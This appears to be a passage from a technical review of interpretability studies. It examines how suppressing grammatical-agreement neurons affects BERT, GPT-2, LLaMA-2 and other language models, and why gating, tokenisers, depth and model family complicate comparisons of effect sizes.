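Six of BLiMP's 16 agreement sets work only with BERT, because the word to predict comes before the word that determines its form. These six include the determiner sets that gave the strongest effects. Even within BERT, Niu and colleagues selected far more neurons for nouns after a determiner than for determiners. One possible reason is that English has few determiners and thousands of nouns, so a single output vector can favour "these" and "those" more easily than it can favour every plural noun.

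For nouns after a determiner, R², the similarity of neuron scores between prompts, was much higher in BERT than in GPT-2 small, although the two models have equally many neurons. For facts, the averages over the 34 relations that Niu and colleagues list are similar, at 0.52 in BERT, 0.55 in GPT-2 and 0.46 in LLaMA-2. The large gap for grammar may arise because BERT can use the rest of the sentence. After "Craig explored that grocery", GPT-2 has to spread its probability over many continuations, whereas BERT's input also includes the full stop after the blank, which shows that a single word is missing.

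In an older study, Mueller and colleagues compared masked and left-to-right models directly. They ranked residual units by their natural indirect effect on subject-verb agreement. They then replaced the units' activations with those from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number, starting with the top-ranked units and adding 0.5 or 1 percent at a time. The combined effect usually rose to a peak and then fell, because the later batches contained many units that worked slightly against agreement. The table gives the percentage of units included at the peak for simple sentences such as "The athlete investigates".

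| Language | Masked model for that language | Multilingual BERT (masked) | GPT-2 medium (left-to-right) | XGLM (left-to-right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8 | 8.7 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| French | 10.6 | 29.8 | – | 24.0 |
| German | 8.7 | 6.7 | – | 18.0 |
| Dutch | 5.8 | 2.9 | – | 37.5 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that agreement neurons are sparser in masked models, except in French. If so, suppressing a few neurons should have more effect in BERT than in GPT-2 or LLaMA-2, whatever their sizes. But the masked models they compared have 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, while GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and XGLM (564 million) have 24 layers. The difference in sparsity could come from size instead.

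They also report that matching the total effect of changing the subject took 1 percent of units in BERT and 17.5 percent in GPT-2 medium. They warn against comparing these figures, because the total effect is often about a hundred times smaller in masked models such as BERT. A smaller total effect takes fewer units to match. In multilingual BERT, the total effect was close to zero for simple sentences, although the effect at the peak was about 340.

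### Plain and gated neurons

In BERT and GPT-2, the non-linear function that gives a neuron's activation is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. A neuron in LLaMA-2 has two lists of input weights, g and u, instead of the single list k. It applies a similar function, SiLU, to one of the two results, which then acts as a gate for the other:

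plain activation = GELU(k · x)

gated activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

GELU never returns less than −0.17, so a plain neuron can push the running state in only one direction to any significant extent. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector, depending on the context. These invented inputs show how:

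| g · x | SiLU(g · x) | u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −1.5 | 0.40 |

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) defines suppression as setting the whole product to zero. Suppose the output vector favours singular verbs and the four rows are four prompts with singular subjects. Suppression then makes the singular verb less likely on two prompts and more likely on the other two, and the average change in its score is zero. Niu and colleagues plot averages over prompts, so such a neuron would look unimportant. Their search could still select it, because the final threshold in LLaMA-2 was often below 50 percent of the prompts.

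Gating can also halve the measured effect of suppressing a neuron that tracks number perfectly. Suppose a plain neuron has an activation of 3 in singular sentences and 0 in plural ones, while a gated neuron has 1.5 and −1.5. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the log ratio in favour of the singular verb. In a singular sentence, swapping in the plural activation lowers the log ratio by 1.5 for both neurons, but suppression lowers it by 1.5 for the plain neuron and only 0.75 for the gated one. Han and colleagues found that swaps lowered accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has gated neurons. They explain that a swap adds misleading information, whereas ablation only removes information.

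Nobody has published the activations of LLaMA-2's verb neurons in singular and plural sentences, so it isn't clear whether either problem affected the original result. Swapping the activations instead of zeroing them would avoid the halving, and plotting each prompt separately would show any cancellation.

A gated neuron also has some output when its gate is closed (g · x is zero or negative). When g · x is negative, SiLU returns a small negative number, down to −0.28, so the neuron passes on a small part of u · x with its sign reversed. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found that between 62 and 83 percent of gates were closed at any one token in ten gated models, including Llama-2-7B.

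These small values matter for grammar when many neurons are involved. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set the gate's input to zero whenever it was negative, which silences a neuron only when its gate is closed. They did this to the 1 percent of neurons in each layer whose gate inputs had the least bell-shaped distributions. Accuracy on BLiMP dropped sharply in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, but doing the same to random neurons did little harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1 percent is about 4,600 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that any single closed neuron has a noticeable effect.

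### Depth, tokenisers and training text

LLaMA-2's 20 additional layers may help offset the loss of early neurons, but not of its singular verb neuron, which is in the last layer. Neighbouring layers also seem to oppose each other only weakly in this model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the cosine between consecutive layers' outputs, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. It averaged between −0.03 and −0.05 in Llama-2-7B and three similar models, compared with −0.13 to −0.22 in a group of five that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

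Depth could still weaken a neuron in the last layer through the final rescaling. The running state is the sum of the word embedding and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, of which GPT-2 small has 24 and LLaMA-2 has 64. If these outputs all had the same size and unrelated directions, the state would be about √(64/24) ≈ 1.6 times as large relative to any one output in LLaMA-2 as in GPT-2 small, and rescaling would shrink a neuron's contribution by that much more. Later layers in trained models can produce larger outputs, so the real factor could be smaller.

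Each of the three models has its own tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads and predicts. Niu and colleagues suspect that this splitting helps BERT recognise plurals, but it can also interfere with the measurement. If one model has a single piece for "crumples" and another splits it into "crumple" and "s", the singular and plural verbs begin with the same piece in the second model. Suppressing a number neuron could then leave the probability of that piece unchanged.

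Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by using only subjects and verbs that were a single piece in the model they were testing. To have enough examples, they added sentences with short, common words such as "cats" and "see". They left out the multilingual model XLM-R because its tokeniser split too many of their words. A comparison of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 would need a list of verbs that are single pieces in both.

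The amount of training text could shift the result in either direction. In Pythia, agreement usually became concentrated in fewer neurons during training, which should make suppressing a few of them more effective. But layers can also come to oppose each other more. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how much having the previous layer's output in its input reduces what a feed-forward part writes in that output's direction. In OLMo-1B, this reduction grew from 0.4 percent of the previous output to 30 percent during training. LLaMA-2's longer training probably also gave it higher starting probabilities, so the same push would produce a smaller percentage change.

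### A fixed number or a fixed fraction of neurons

For verbs with singular subjects, Niu and colleagues suppressed five of GPT-2's 36,864 MLP neurons and one of LLaMA-2's 352,256:

5 / 36,864 = 0.0136 percent

1 / 352,256 = 0.00028 percent

The fraction of neurons suppressed was 48 times as large in GPT-2 as in LLaMA-2, and matching it in LLaMA-2 would have taken about 48 neurons. For plural subjects, the sets had ten neurons in GPT-2 and three in LLaMA-2. The fractions differ by a factor of 32, so a matching set in LLaMA-2 would have had about 96 neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb in Llama 3.1 8B, so sets of 48 or 96 might have had a clear effect in LLaMA-2 too, if the search ranked the right neurons at the top.

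Which model shows the larger push can depend on whether the push is divided by the number of suppressed neurons or by the fraction of the model's neurons that were suppressed. By the earlier estimate from the plots' axis limits, the push per suppressed neuron is about three times as large in GPT-2 as in LLaMA-2, but the push per fraction of neurons suppressed is about three times as large in LLaMA-2. Both ratios are estimates, not measurements.

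Suppressing a fixed number of neurons tests how much a model depends on its few most important ones, while suppressing a fixed fraction tests whether the number it depends on grows in proportion to its size. Suppose agreement depends on 20 equally important neurons in a model of GPT-2's size. A model of LLaMA-2's size might also depend on 20, or on 191, the same fraction of its neurons. The table shows how much of the agreement mechanism each test would remove.

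| Neurons needed in the larger model | Small model, 5 suppressed | Larger model, 5 suppressed | Larger model, 48 suppressed (same fraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 191 | 25% | 2.6% | 25% |

The relative-importance explanation predicts a weaker effect in the larger model only when researchers suppress the same number of neurons in both models. Niu and colleagues suppressed fewer neurons in the larger model, and also a smaller fraction of its neurons.

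### The same fraction in seven models

Kryvosheieva and colleagues suppressed a fixed fraction of residual units, rather than MLP neurons, in seven models from different families. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they used half of the sentence pairs to find the 1 percent of units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy over all 67 sets, in percentage points.

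| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Units suppressed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 48 | 768 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 28 | 860 | 3.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 3.2 | 22 | 675 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 32 | 983 | 5.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.3 | 34 | 870 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 6.9 | 30 | 1,228 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 32 | 1,310 | 12.72 |

(Kryvosheieva and colleagues name the model only for the last three losses. The table assumes that the other four are in the order of their list of models.)

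The larger models did not lose less accuracy. The rank correlation between size and loss is slightly positive, at about 0.3, but with only seven models that is no evidence of a trend. The differences between families are much clearer. Mistral lost 17 times as much accuracy as DeepSeek, although the two are similar in size, width and depth.

Compared with GPT-2 XL, the effect is less than a fifth as large in DeepSeek but three times as large in Mistral. Comparing one smaller model with one larger model can therefore suggest that the effect shrinks or grows with size, depending on which models are chosen. The original comparison of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 used only one such pair.

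The size of the fraction also matters, because a larger set does more general damage.

| Units suppressed | Average loss, selected units | Average loss, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1 percent | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5 percent | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

At 5 percent, most of the loss depends little on which units Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected. Even the smallest of these fractions is about 37 times the fraction of MLP neurons that Niu and colleagues suppressed in GPT-2 for singular verbs.

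Setting units to zero may not be an equivalent intervention in every model family either. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the test, this time setting units to the average activation over all units and layers. This lowered scores by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones, so the gap shrank from 5.93 to 2.06. In five of the models, the average is so close to zero that the two methods produced almost the same losses across the 67 sets, with correlations of 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and only 0.54 in GPT-2 XL, where average activations are often well away from zero.

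### What a comparison across families can show

Comparing models from different families can still provide good evidence for some claims. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a finding about one model's internal mechanisms should carry over to another. He defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and lists five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. They can have the same function, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar weights.

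Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps at every size, though somewhat earlier in larger models. The layers they appeared in varied more, even between runs of the same size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that runs of Pythia-14M learned to handle ambiguous words along very similar paths but had the key attention heads in different layers. A difference in layers between GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 may therefore not be due to their size or architecture, since two runs of the same model can also differ this way.

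Results shared across model families are most useful for supporting claims that a mechanism exists or has a certain general form. If BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 all have neurons that affect grammatical agreement, then such neurons don't depend on masked prediction, a particular tokeniser or plain activation functions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that, across their seven models taken together, the units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers. Niu and colleagues used a different search and a different kind of neuron, but most of the verb neurons they chose in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are also near the end. This match makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of either search.

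The strength of an effect is harder to compare. Kong and colleagues found that their intervention harmed grammar in all three families, but less in Qwen3-8B than in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are of similar size. A simple formula shows why one model from each family isn't enough to measure the influence of size:

effect = a + b × log(number of neurons)

Here a stands for everything specific to the family, such as gating and training text, and b is the influence of size. For GPT-2 small and LLaMA-2-7B, the difference in effect is

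a_LLaMA − a_GPT + 2.26b

because the natural logarithm of 352,256 / 36,864 is 2.26. One measured difference can't determine both b and the difference between the families. With two sizes from the same family, a cancels out and the comparison gives b directly, apart from the variation between training runs.

A negative b in several families would support the claim much more strongly than a decline in one family would. If size had no influence and chance decided which model in each pair showed the weaker effect, it would be the larger model half the time. The larger model would show the weaker effect in all of five independent pairs only 1 time in 32. Families that differ in gating, tokeniser and training text are especially useful for this test, because a trend that appears in all of them can't depend on any one of those features.
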